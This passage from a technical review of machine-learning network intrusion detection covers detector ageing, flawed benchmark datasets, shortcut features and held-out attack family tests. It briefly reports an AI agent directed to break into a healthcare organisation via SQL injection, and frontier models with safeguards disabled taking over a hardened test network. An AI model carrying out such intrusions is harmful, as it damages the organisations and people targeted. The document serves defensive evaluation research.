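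A quiet intrusion, by contrast, barely changes $p$. If someone uses a new technique to steal a database over ten flows in a month with a million attack flows, the detector could miss all ten without any visible effect on recall.

If the number of known attacks doubles while the number of new ones stays the same, $p$ roughly halves and overall recall rises, even though the detector misses as many new attacks as before. A rise in overall recall is therefore not evidence that a detector has become better at detecting new attacks.

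Overall recall alone isn't enough to work out why it fell, which limits the formula's practical use. A fall from 0.98 to 0.907 could mean that 10% of attacks are new, or equally that none are new and recall on known attacks has slipped to 0.907. To tell these apart, somebody has to label a sample of recent attacks and check which had examples in training.

### How long attacks recur

Steady detection from month to month depends on $p$ staying small, which requires attackers to keep using methods already in the training data. There is plenty of evidence that they do, but most of it is about the weaknesses they exploit, not the traffic they produce.

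Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It said attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks with cheap open models, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel". The NCSC added that the tools gave the agents only what a typical attacker could already get.

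*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that used an old method. The attacker told an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, with hardly any further instruction. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through a web form or address. Attackers have used SQL injection since the late 1990s, and examples are easy to find for a training set.

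The centre's annual review similarly found that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and social engineering, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

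Attackers also use the same tools for years. Mirai dates from 2016, and they were still spreading new variants of it in spring 2026. Even in the firewall study's worst-case test, at least 64% of events had names already in the training data.

It is easy to read too much into the 88% figure, because a familiar way in keeps $p$ small only if the traffic is also familiar. "Exploiting a public-facing application" covers both ten-year-old flaws and flaws found yesterday, and the two may produce very different requests. Misuse of a valid account is a very familiar attack, but it can consist entirely of normal-looking logins.

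Threat analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build software and malware for each individual operation, which makes it harder to group malware into families. This is compatible with the centre's statement, because a new program may exploit an old flaw. A detector that relies on strings left by a common tool would lose that clue, but one that has learned what an SQL injection looks like might still recognize the attack.

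The weaknesses that attackers exploit may also be new. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. They succeeded in every completed run and devised new techniques (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

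The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test isn't evidence that criminals were doing this in December 2026, but it makes it risky to assume that $p$ will stay as low as it has been, because the effort of inventing an attack for a single target used to help keep it low.

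### Slow change also does damage

Recall on known attacks isn't constant either. Both the attacks and benign traffic change, so a boundary that fitted them at training time fits less and less well. Even in Zaro's data, which covered only five days, the convolutional network's recall on known attacks was 96.2% on the time split, compared with 99.9% on the random split. The three models' false alarm rates also rose, from the 1% their thresholds were set for to between 1.4% and 1.6% on later benign flows. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that is 4,000 to 6,000 extra alarms daily.

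Evidence over longer periods with a fixed set of classes is easier to find in a neighbouring field, website fingerprinting. It tries to recognise which site someone is visiting through Tor, an anonymity network, from the pattern of encrypted traffic. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) tested several classifiers two and six months after training. The F1 of the one that aged best fell from 0.972 to 0.907 after two months and to 0.754 after six. The sites were presumably the same, but their pages had changed. Web pages may well change faster than attack tools, so these figures warn that detection of known attacks may also decline but don't provide an estimate of how much.

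A detector can also seem to age steadily when known attacks change and new ones arrive at the same time. Some malware uses an algorithm to generate thousands of domain names through which it can contact its operator. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of such names, training each on data up to a given year and testing it on later years. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the algorithms that appeared afterwards. Those trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but became much worse within one or two years. This smooth decline probably comes largely from the arrival of many new algorithms, each of which adds a little to $p$.

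The choice of features affects how quickly a detector ages. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) selected features whose statistics changed little over time in UGR16, a dataset of real network traffic. They included some that describe the connections between machines, reasoning that a scan has to contact many machines whatever its packets look like. On retained expectancy, their measure of how well detection lasts, the stable features scored 0.60 in the final test interval and the basic flow features scored 0.38. If missing attack classes were the only cause of decline, changing the features would be less likely to help this much.

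The loss of performance over time also depends on the type of model. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) used about three million flows each from January 2011, 2016 and 2021, all recorded on a link between Japan and the United States. Tree-based models did well within a period but lost a lot of performance across periods, while a neural network that combines convolution with a memory of earlier inputs lost less. Four automatic anomaly detectors, not people, labeled the flows, so some of the loss may reflect changes in what those detectors flagged.

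The longest continuous record is Kyoto-2006+, which contains traffic collected from November 2006 to December 2015 by 348 honeypots at Kyoto University. Honeypots are computers set up as bait that start no connections of their own. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) trained eleven methods on traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on held-back data from those years, on data from 2011 to 2013, and on data from 2014 to 2015. The methods were trained without labels, so they learned what most of the traffic looked like and gave high scores to whatever differed from it.

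One of them was a small BERT with about 340,000 weights and no pretraining. It learned to predict hidden values in a flow record, and a flow counted as suspicious if the predictions were poor. Its AUROC was 0.845 on the training years, 0.861 on 2011 to 2013 and 0.282 on 2014 to 2015. Chance is 0.5, so in 2014 to 2015 the model ranked attacks as more normal than benign traffic in most comparisons between the two.

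Most of the other methods scored higher than BERT in the final years, but even the best reached only 0.504, which is not meaningfully better than chance. They differed more in the middle period, 2011 to 2013. Of the ten that had worked on the training years, five stayed above 0.70 and the other five had already fallen to between 0.44 and 0.55. How long a detector lasts evidently depends on the method as well as the traffic.

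Dragoi and colleagues found that attacks from 2014 and 2015 resembled normal traffic from the training years, while normal traffic itself had changed greatly. They suggest that one cause was a jump in DNS traffic (the look-ups that turn domain names into addresses), from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Such a large shift in a bait network may have little in common with changes in an office network, and a model trained on labelled attacks could have reacted differently.

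BERT's month-by-month scores on normal traffic declined slowly for years and then dropped suddenly just before 2014. A change in ordinary traffic was a large part of the cause, although on a chart the drop looks much like the arrival of a new attack class. A team that responded only by collecting examples of new attacks would not have fixed that part of the problem.

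## Preparing the data: duplicates, wrong labels and accidental clues

Flaws in the data can inflate a detector's test score, whichever model is used. The detector can classify a test flow correctly by memorising a copy of it in the training set, or, if every attack came from one machine, by recognising that machine. The steps that prevent this are done before the data is split into training and test sets, and their order matters.

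### Start from a corrected release

Many published experiments use CIC-IDS2017 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and both have serious faults. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets and features, badly constructed flows, incoherent timestamps and wrong labels. Several of these errors come from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the recorded packets into flow records. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), CICFlowMeter ended TCP connections wrongly because of a timing flaw, miscalculated features and misidentified protocols. If the program cuts a connection too early, the remaining packets can become a separate flow whose duration and packet counts don't match any real connection.

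Three research groups did much of the repair work, as Zaro recounts. Engelen's group documented the errors in flow construction and labelling and released corrected data. It revised over 20% of the traffic, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). Liu's group measured how common such errors were across datasets and released improved versions. Lanvin's group showed that the errors substantially change reported detection scores, and its release fixed mislabelled port scans and duplicated captures that Engelen's correction had missed. Scores on the original files are therefore not comparable with scores on a corrected release, and readers can't tell from the name "CIC-IDS2017" alone which data an experiment used.

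Relabelling cannot repair an attack that failed during recording. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that the FTP password guessing and SlowHTTPTest attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contain only SYN and RST packets. A SYN packet starts a connection attempt and an RST packet rejects or ends it, so the traffic contains no password guesses. A detector with perfect recall on these classes has learned to recognise failed connections. *NetSentry* removed the faulty traffic and added its own recordings.

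The improved CIC-IDS2017 also has an "Attempted" label, for flows that belong to an attack but in which the attack never took place. Zaro followed its creators' advice and counted these flows as benign. That suits a detector meant to recognise harmful traffic, but a security team may well want alarms for failed attacks too. The firewall data of Bui and colleagues, for example, has a separate class for unsuccessful attempts.

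Dates also need checking because any time-ordered split depends on them. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 ran from 14 February to 2 March 2018. If its files write the day first and the parser expects the month first, the parser will read 01/03 as 3 January and 02/03 as 3 February. It can't read 14/02 as month-first, so it may silently switch to day-first for that row. The last two days of the recording then move to the front, and the detector trains on traffic recorded after the traffic it is tested on. A 12-hour clock without AM or PM causes the same problem within a day. Comparing the first and last flow of each attack with the published schedule catches both errors.

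### Remove duplicates in the form the model receives

Zaro dropped the flow IDs, addresses, ports and timestamps from the improved CIC-IDS2017, then removed rows with missing or infinite values, which left 2,099,971 flows. Of these, 384,774 (18%) were exact duplicates or had conflicting labels, even though this was a corrected release. Conflicting flows have identical features but different labels, so no detector could classify all of them correctly.

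Identifiers such as timestamps and flow IDs have to be removed before searching for duplicates. Two probes from a port scan can agree on every measured feature but differ in these fields, so a search for identical rows would miss them. For a language model, it is best to compare the final token sequences, because two payloads that differ only after BERT's 512-token limit become the same input once truncated.

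Both removals make the test less realistic. Real scans and floods repeat themselves, so after deduplication the false-positive rate describes distinct flows, not the number of alarms a team would get in a day. Storing the number of copies beside each test flow lets a builder calculate both. Conflicting flows may include attacks that look exactly like normal traffic, and discarding those makes the test easier than real use. A builder should at least publish how many conflicting flows were discarded.

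Class counts after each step are useful for the same reason. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts in papers that used CIC-IDS2017 and found that no two papers had the same counts. The counts also show which results are based on very little data. After cleaning, Zaro had only 104 web-attack flows, 32 of them in each test set, so a single flow changed the detection rate by about three percentage points.

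### Keep each session on one side of the split

A search for exact duplicates misses packets that differ but come from the same connection. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, measured how much such packets can inflate a score. Their main example was ET-BERT, a relative of BERT pretrained on the bytes of network packets instead of English text. The model had to identify which of 120 websites a single encrypted packet belonged to, which is traffic classification rather than attack detection. ET-BERT was 97.4% accurate when the researchers split the data packet by packet, and 28.0% accurate when they kept all packets of a flow on the same side of the split.

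TCP explains much of the difference. It numbers the bytes in each direction of a connection, starting from a random 32-bit value, and each side acknowledges the other's numbers. Packets from one connection therefore carry similar pairs of numbers, and hardly any other connection has pairs close to theirs. If some of a connection's packets are in the training data, the model can match a test packet to them and reuse their label. TCP timestamps, which many machines add to each packet, also link packets from the same connection.

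Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation on the packet-by-packet split. They randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in both the training and test data, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 52.2%. This is better evidence for the role of these fields than the drop to 28.0%, because the two splits compared there also differed in how the training data was sampled. The researchers then left the fields intact and replaced ET-BERT's pretrained weights with random ones. After fine-tuning, accuracy was still 97.1%, so the original score provides almost no information about the value of pretraining.

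A detector that receives one record per flow can't match packets in this way, but a single flood can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. Zaro's random split put flows from the same attack session in both the training and test sets, and Zaro calls the resulting detection rates of 99.9% to 100% an upper limit, not an estimate of performance in the field. For such data, all flows from an attack run (one tool used by one attacker over one stretch of time) need to stay in the same set.

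No single grouping works for every dataset. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, classified encrypted traffic by type of service, such as video conferencing or online games. On mobile recordings with one app each, their model's macro-F1 was 0.992 with a random split and 0.567 when they kept each recording on one side of the split. On a month of traffic from a national research network, macro-F1 was about 0.78 whether they split at random, by time, by day or by client, but it fell to 0.588 when they kept each server on one side.

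The 0.567 probably overstates the leakage, because several apps had only one or two recordings. In one split, all the Roblox traffic went into the test set, so the model had to recognise its category from a different app. Attack datasets often have the same problem. If an attack ran only once, keeping that run together in the test set removes the whole class from training, and the model is then tested on a new attack.

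### Fields that identify the recording

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the attack. In CIC-IDS2017, the source address is an obvious shortcut. The dataset's benign traffic imitates 25 users, while all its attacks came from four machines, as *NetSentry* describes. A model that receives source addresses can score well by flagging those four machines.

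Leaving addresses in the data can even spoil a test on new attacks. Suppose a builder removes all web attacks from the training data but keeps the addresses. If the machine that launched the web attacks also launched the password guessing that remains in training, the detector may flag both because of the address. It would then appear to recognise an attack class it had never seen, but the result wouldn't carry over to attacks from other machines.

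Models that read raw packet bytes receive such fields automatically, while a serialised flow includes only those the developer writes out. The table lists the main fields that may act as accidental clues.

| Field | What it can give away | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| IP and MAC addresses | The attacker's or victim's machine | Remove, or reduce to "internal" and "external" |
| Client port | The individual connection | Remove |
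| Server port | The service that the lab chose to attack | Test with and without it |
| TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers | The individual connection | Use differences between packets |
| TCP timestamps | The connection and the time of recording | Use differences between packets |
| Time-to-live (TTL) | The operating system and the distance to the sender | Test with and without it |
| TCP window size | The operating system and how busy the network was | Test with and without it |
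| Server name in an encrypted connection's opening message | The label, if the dataset's makers derived it from the name | Remove in that case |

TTL is a counter that each router lowers by one, so that lost packets don't circulate forever. Linux usually starts it at 64 and Windows at 128. In a lab where a Linux machine attacks and Windows users browse, TTL alone could separate much of the malicious traffic from the benign.

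Removing the addresses is not enough. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) tested ET-BERT and YaTC in *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments. YaTC treats the bytes of a flow's packets like an image. The task was again website classification, with ten sites from each of two datasets. With the preprocessing that the models' developers proposed, ET-BERT reached an average accuracy of 0.91 and YaTC 0.93. When the researchers randomised the fields that could leak the label, the session or the time of recording, and retrained the models, accuracy fell to 0.59 for ET-BERT and 0.68 for YaTC.

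Random guessing among ten sites would score 0.10, so both models still had useful information. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers' own preprocessing already leaves out IP addresses for both models, and YaTC's also sets the ports to zero, as Zhao and colleagues note. Most of the drop in score therefore probably came from less obvious fields, such as the sequence numbers and timestamps in the TCP header.

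Keeping all of a flow's packets on one side of the train/test split doesn't remove shortcuts, because a training flow and a test flow can share an address. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of split to test application classification. Leaving in the addresses and ports still raised ET-BERT's macro-F1 from 60.0% to 85.2% and YaTC's from 74.4% to 92.9%.

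In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied this overlap directly by controlling what share of source addresses appeared in both the training and test data for encrypted traffic classification. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised ET-BERT's accuracy by 32 points and a simple linear classifier's by 33. The gain fell to about 8 points when the researchers masked the addresses and ports, so the remaining fields apparently still carried some information about the source machine.

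They also tested USTC-TFC, a dataset of ten benign applications and ten kinds of malware, which is closer to attack detection. YaTC's macro-F1 was 99.1% when flows from the same machine could be in both the training and test sets, and 75.2% when each machine that opened connections was in only one. A linear classifier's score fell about as much, so this weakness isn't specific to pretrained models.

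USTC-TFC may contain a shortcut that no choice of fields can remove. According to Sharma and colleagues, its benign traffic came from a traffic-simulation appliance and its malware traffic from real networks. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, all six pretrained models separated malicious from benign packets with at least 97.6% accuracy, even when packets from the same flow were kept together. The malware may be easy to recognise, or the models may be distinguishing the appliance from real networks. A builder would need benign and malicious traffic from the same network to tell which.

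### How to find shortcuts

The easiest check is to predict the label from one field at a time, using a small decision tree and the same split as the real experiment. Sharma and colleagues did this for the mobile recordings and reached a macro-F1 of 0.999 from the server address alone and 0.983 from the recording's identifier. A model could therefore have matched published results without learning anything about traffic.

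In an earlier version of their data, they also found 11,985 rows with the value 0 in the protocol column, 99.9% of them in one class. The zero meant that a preprocessing script had failed to read the field. Only one of the scripts produced it, so the column indicated which script had processed the data.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called BiasSeeker that ranks all packet fields in this way without training a classifier. They applied it to 19 public datasets for classifying VPN traffic, malware and applications. For a field $X$ and the labels $Y$, it calculates adjusted mutual information:

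$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - E[I(X;Y)]}$$

Here $I$ is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, $H$ is the uncertainty in each variable, and $E[I]$ is the expected value of $I$ if the labels were shuffled. A person then judges whether the highest-ranked fields have a plausible connection with the class. Addresses and ports ranked near the top for all three tasks.

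The adjustment prevents a field with many different values from looking predictive by chance, but it can also hide a shortcut. If every packet has its own sequence number, the raw information is high, but so is the value expected by chance, so the adjusted score is about zero. Grouping the numbers into ranges first makes it easier to see that neighbouring values share a label. Ranking fields one at a time can also miss two fields that predict the label only in combination.

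A high rank also doesn't prove that a trained model depends on the field. When Yu and colleagues classified VPN traffic using only the destination port, keeping flows together lowered macro-F1 by 48 points, a clear sign of a shortcut. But when they removed the port from a model that used all the fields and retrained it, the score fell by only 0.1 points, presumably because other fields carried the same information.

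To see which fields a model uses, the builder can randomise a field or set it to zero and measure the change in performance. Changing the field only in the test data shows how much a trained detector depends on it, although the unfamiliar values may also cause errors. Changing it in both the training and test data shows how well a detector can do without it. The two results can differ greatly. On USTC-TFC, setting all IP addresses to zero only in the test data lowered YaTC's macro-F1 from 99.4% to 88.4%, and retraining with the zeros raised it to 99.5%.

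The loss from changing addresses only in the test data matters to anyone with a finished detector, because the detector will encounter unfamiliar addresses on a new network without being retrained. Replacing the original addresses with random but realistic ones imitates this better than replacing them with zeros.

To check whether the features reveal where an event came from, the builder can also train a classifier to predict the source dataset, or the day of recording, from the inputs the detector will receive. This works best with only benign events, because the classifier then can't use differences between attacks. Accuracy far above chance means that the detector could recognise the recording, though it doesn't prove that it does.

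Classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models have the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained such classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets and rotates which part serves as the test set, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than testing on a dataset left out of training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so the source often revealed the label. However, removing 14 features Fomin identified as shortcuts lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap between the two kinds of test.

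### What it costs to remove a field

A field that identifies the recording may also contain real evidence. In the website experiments by Zhao and colleagues, removing IP addresses cut a random forest's macro-F1 from 78.0% to 39.4%. Part of that drop came from losing useful information, because an IP address helps identify a website for as long as the site keeps that address. Wang and colleagues therefore argue against removing every suspect field automatically. On an industrial network where machines rarely change address, for instance, a connection from an unfamiliar address could be a useful warning.

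Their experiments also show how much the effect of removing addresses and ports depends on the data. NetMamba, another model pretrained on packet bytes, identified ten ransomware families with an accuracy of 0.39. Setting addresses and ports to zero lowered this to 0.29, while setting TCP timestamps to zero raised it slightly, to 0.41. On USTC-TFC, removing addresses and ports lowered accuracy by only about 1.4 points. The ten-point drop on ransomware could reflect servers that the criminals really used or habits of the lab that ran the malware, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

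The server port is perhaps the hardest field to decide whether to keep. Port 22 usually means SSH, which helps a detector interpret a series of short connections as repeated logins. But if a lab attacked only one machine's port 22 and none of its benign users logged in remotely, the port alone predicts the attack. Removing the port prevents that shortcut but also makes real password guessing harder to recognise.

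Sometimes the useful part of a field can be kept. The difference between successive sequence numbers reflects how much data a packet carried, and the difference between TCP timestamps reflects the time between packets. Neither depends on the random starting value. For malware, Wang and colleagues found that raw timestamps were much more closely associated with the labels than relative times, which suggests that much of the raw field's predictive value came from how the traffic was recorded.

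Other fields depend on network conditions. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured how much each field's distribution changed using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 2.36 for TCP window size and 0.06 for packet length. A detector that relies on window size could therefore get worse when the network becomes busy, even if the attacks stay the same.

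The most direct way to settle a doubtful case is to train the detector with and without the field and test both versions on a second network, much as Atif and Ali did when they removed features in stages. If the version with the field does better on the original recording but worse on the second network, the field was probably helping the detector recognise the recording.

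## Holding whole attack families out of training

An ordinary split puts every attack class into the training data, so even a test on clean data won't show how a detector handles new attacks. Builders don't have examples of future attacks, but they can make a recorded attack family new to the detector by removing every example of it from the training data. This is called a held-out family test, or leave-one-attack-family-out, and it requires one extra training run per family.

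### The procedure

1. Group the attack classes into families before looking at any results.
2. Remove one family from everything that gets fitted to data, including feature scaling, the choice of settings and the decision about when to stop training.
3. Train the detector again on benign traffic and the remaining families. A language model has to start from its pretrained weights, because an already fine-tuned detector would keep what it learned about the missing family.
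4. Set the alarm threshold using only benign validation traffic. For an FPR of 1%, it is the score that 1% of those benign events exceed.
5. Measure how much of the missing family scores above the threshold. Also record the FPR on benign test traffic and the detection rate for the families that stayed in training.
6. Put the family back, remove the next one, and repeat everything with several random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in sampling and training).

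Let $s_{-f}(x)$ be the attack score from a detector trained without family $f$, and $t_{-f}$ its threshold. The result for that family is

$$r_f = \frac{\text{number of test events } x \text{ in } f \text{ with } s_{-f}(x) > t_{-f}}{\text{number of test events in } f}$$

Sarhan and colleagues call $r_f$ the zero-day detection rate. It should be compared with the detection rate for the same family when that family was in training, because otherwise a low $r_f$ could mean only that the attack is hard to detect. In one of their datasets, for example, the detectors did somewhat worse on denial-of-service attacks even when they had trained on them.

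### How wide a family should be

When families are defined narrowly, the test can become very easy. *Jev-IDS* (2026) used NSL-KDD, an old benchmark, and counted 300 of 1,126 test attacks as novel because their specific type was not in the training file. All 300 belonged to broad categories, such as denial of service or probing, that had training examples. *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection* (2022) questions whether such a test concerns new attacks. In the DARPA 1998 data, one attack in the training set overloads a web server with requests whose addresses contain many slashes, and another, found only in the test set, overloads it with requests that have many headers.

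Ghosh, Jameel and El Gamal (2023), in *A Study on Transferability of Deep Learning Models for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a neural network on benign traffic and one attack class at a time from CIC-IDS2017, then tested it on the other classes. With the original training data, they saw clear transfer only among denial-of-service and DDoS attacks. Two of these, Slowloris and Slowhttptest, are essentially the same attack carried out with different tools. Both keep a server's connections occupied by sending data very slowly. Holding out only one of them therefore tests whether the detector still works when the tool changes.

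Transfer also sometimes worked in only one direction. Training on GoldenEye, a tool that floods a web server and holds its connections open, helped the network detect DDoS, but training on DDoS did not help it detect GoldenEye. Some of the transfer may have come from the destination port. Ghosh and colleagues left it in the data, and their feature analysis selected it for every pair of attacks they examined.

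DoS and DDoS attacks resemble each other on other networks too. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), a detector trained on DDoS traffic did very well on DoS attacks from other networks, although those attacks worked by different means. Holding DDoS out of training while keeping DoS is therefore usually an easy test, and removing both makes it harder.

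However, merging attacks into one family whenever training on one helps detect the other would be a mistake. The remaining families would be hard to detect by construction, so the average would underestimate detection of real new attacks, some of which resemble old ones. It is better to publish the grouping and report both a narrow and a wide version of the test.

### Four detectors and six families

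Zaro ran the test on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 dataset with five seeds and a false positive rate of 1%, treating DoS and DDoS as separate families. Each run used 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows per attack family for training, and another 20,000 benign flows to set the threshold. Zaro left out the Infiltration and Heartbleed families entirely because they had only 36 and 11 flows.

The detectors were a random forest, XGBoost (which, like LightGBM, adds trees that correct the errors of earlier trees), a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a small transformer. All four detected at least 99.9% of attacks from families in the training data. The table gives the average detection rate for each family when that family was left out of training.

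| Missing family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
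| Average of families | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

None of the four models is a pretrained language model. The transformer uses attention, as BERT does, but it has only two layers and was trained from scratch on 82 numeric features, so its 22.8% is not an estimate of how a fine-tuned BERT would perform.

DDoS raises every average; without that row, the averages would be 71%, 28%, 11% and 7%. In the reverse case, detecting DoS after training on DDoS, the tree models caught nearly all of the DoS traffic and the neural networks caught about 4%. The neural networks' low rate is surprising because Ghosh and colleagues' network learned from DDoS alone to detect Hulk, which makes up most of the DoS traffic in the original dataset. The two studies used different dataset releases, features and thresholds, so it is hard to say why their results disagree.

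The averages also don't show how much the results varied between seeds. The random forest caught between 81% and 85% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and between 23% and 26% with the other three, so no run was close to its 48% average. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four, so someone who trained it only once could have reported either result.

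Small families make this worse, and Zaro draws no conclusions about botnets or web attacks individually. Averaging only the four large families barely changes the random forest's result (76.0%) but raises XGBoost's to 53.0%. Weighting the families by their number of test flows raises the random forest's result to 85.1% and XGBoost's to 70.0%, because DoS and DDoS then dominate the average. Papers should state which average they use.

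Zaro repeated the test on the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three seeds and without the transformer. The averages were 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN. The tree models again had trouble with port scans and web attacks, but XGBoost caught 100% of unseen password guessing, compared with 4.2% on the other dataset. The 1D-CNN caught only 40.6% of DDoS, which had been easy for every model on the other dataset. A list of families that a detector "can generalise to" may therefore hold only for the dataset it was tested on.

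### Do simple alternatives catch more?

A detector that never trains on attacks might do better, since all attacks are equally new to it. Zaro trained two such detectors on benign flows alone. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to flows that a few splits separate from the rest. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each flow, then uses the reconstruction error as its score.

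At the same 1% FPR, the isolation forest caught 10.5% of attacks on average and the autoencoder 4.6%. Benign traffic includes many odd flows, and at this threshold an attack has to look stranger than 99% of benign traffic to raise an alarm. Port scans were the exception, and the isolation forest caught 61.0% of them, more than the random forest did.

Zaro also retrained the tree models to name the attack family. The retrained models raised an alarm when an attack class had the highest probability, or when "benign" did but with low confidence. This is the simplest way to use softmax confidence to reject unfamiliar inputs. The average for families held out of training fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from botnets, which had 221 test flows.

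The rejection rule had the same detection rate as an ordinary attack score in every run, so any change from the earlier results must have come from training with separate attack classes. The rates matched because, when "benign" is the most probable class, low confidence means a low probability of "benign", and both scores rank those flows in the same order. Flows for which an attack class was the most probable were above the threshold under either score. Zaro did not test stronger methods of rejecting unknown inputs.

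### Altered copies of known attacks are not a substitute

Altering known attacks takes less work than holding families out because it requires no retraining. But Zaro's detectors caught more than 90% of the altered attacks and a much smaller share of attacks from families left out of training.

The earlier toy detector judges a flow only by its number of packets. Halving a flood from 10,000 packets to 5,000 lowers its attack probability only from 95% to 89%. That result doesn't show how well the detector catches password guessing in flows of 20 packets, which it gives an attack probability of 0.6%.

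To test whether the alterations were too weak to fool the tree models, Zaro ran an exact search on a sample of flows for any permitted change that would avoid an alarm. At least 99.8% of the random forest's sampled flows had no such change, and XGBoost was just as robust. But XGBoost caught only about half as much of the families held out of training as the random forest did, so robustness doesn't help in choosing between them.

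Larger changes don't solve the problem. When Zaro allowed changes of roughly fivefold in a typical feature, the most damaging search cut the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 18.7%, but the random forest still caught 99.8% of the altered attacks. The random forest missed about half of the unseen port scans, so a test using the larger changes would still have greatly overestimated how well it detects them. Blends of two attack families, which lie between attacks the detectors were trained on, were not much better as stand-ins. The detectors caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of them.

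Most of the altered flows also couldn't occur in real network traffic. For example, the byte rate in some didn't equal bytes divided by duration. Zaro corrected these values and reran the main attacks, and the gap remained.

### A high AUROC can accompany very low detection

When port scans were left out of training, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on them but caught only 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. Both results can hold because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than a security team could handle.

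Suppose every port scan scored higher than exactly 95% of benign flows. The AUROC would be 0.95, which most readers would consider very good. But a threshold set for a 1% FPR is higher than 99% of benign scores, so the detector would miss every port scan. To catch them, the team would have to accept a 5% FPR, which is 50,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day.

AUROC can also mislead someone choosing between models. Averaged over the held-out families, it was 0.963 for the random forest and 0.966 for XGBoost, although the random forest caught nearly twice as much attack traffic. For DDoS, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.959 but detected only 0.6% of the attacks.

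Other summary scores can be even more misleading. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, report a weighted F1 above 0.998 on held-out families while the detection rate fell to zero. Weighted F1 can stay high when a detector misses a small attack family, as long as it correctly classifies the plentiful benign traffic.

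### Why other studies report different results

Sarhan and colleagues reported much more optimistic results. They held out each of the nine attack classes in UNSW-NB15 in turn and tested a random forest and a small neural network. Average detection of the held-out class was 80.7% for the random forest and 85.5% for the neural network. These averages rose to 87.4% and 92.5% when they recalculated the features from the same recorded packets in NetFlow format, a common standard for flow records.

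The features also changed which attacks were hard to detect. With the original features, the hardest were "Fuzzers", attacks that send a program random input to find a way to break it. The random forest caught 14.8% of them and the neural network 20.1%. With the NetFlow features, the same models caught 51.3% and 76.2%. But the random forest's detection rate for "Exploits" fell from 94.4% to 59.3%. Both feature sets describe the same traffic, so how new an attack is to a detector depends partly on the choice of features.

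*VX-One* (2026) also found fuzzing hard to detect. On held-out families from UNSW-NB15, its four main methods had median AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.991, but every method scored lower on fuzzing, between 0.65 and 0.87.

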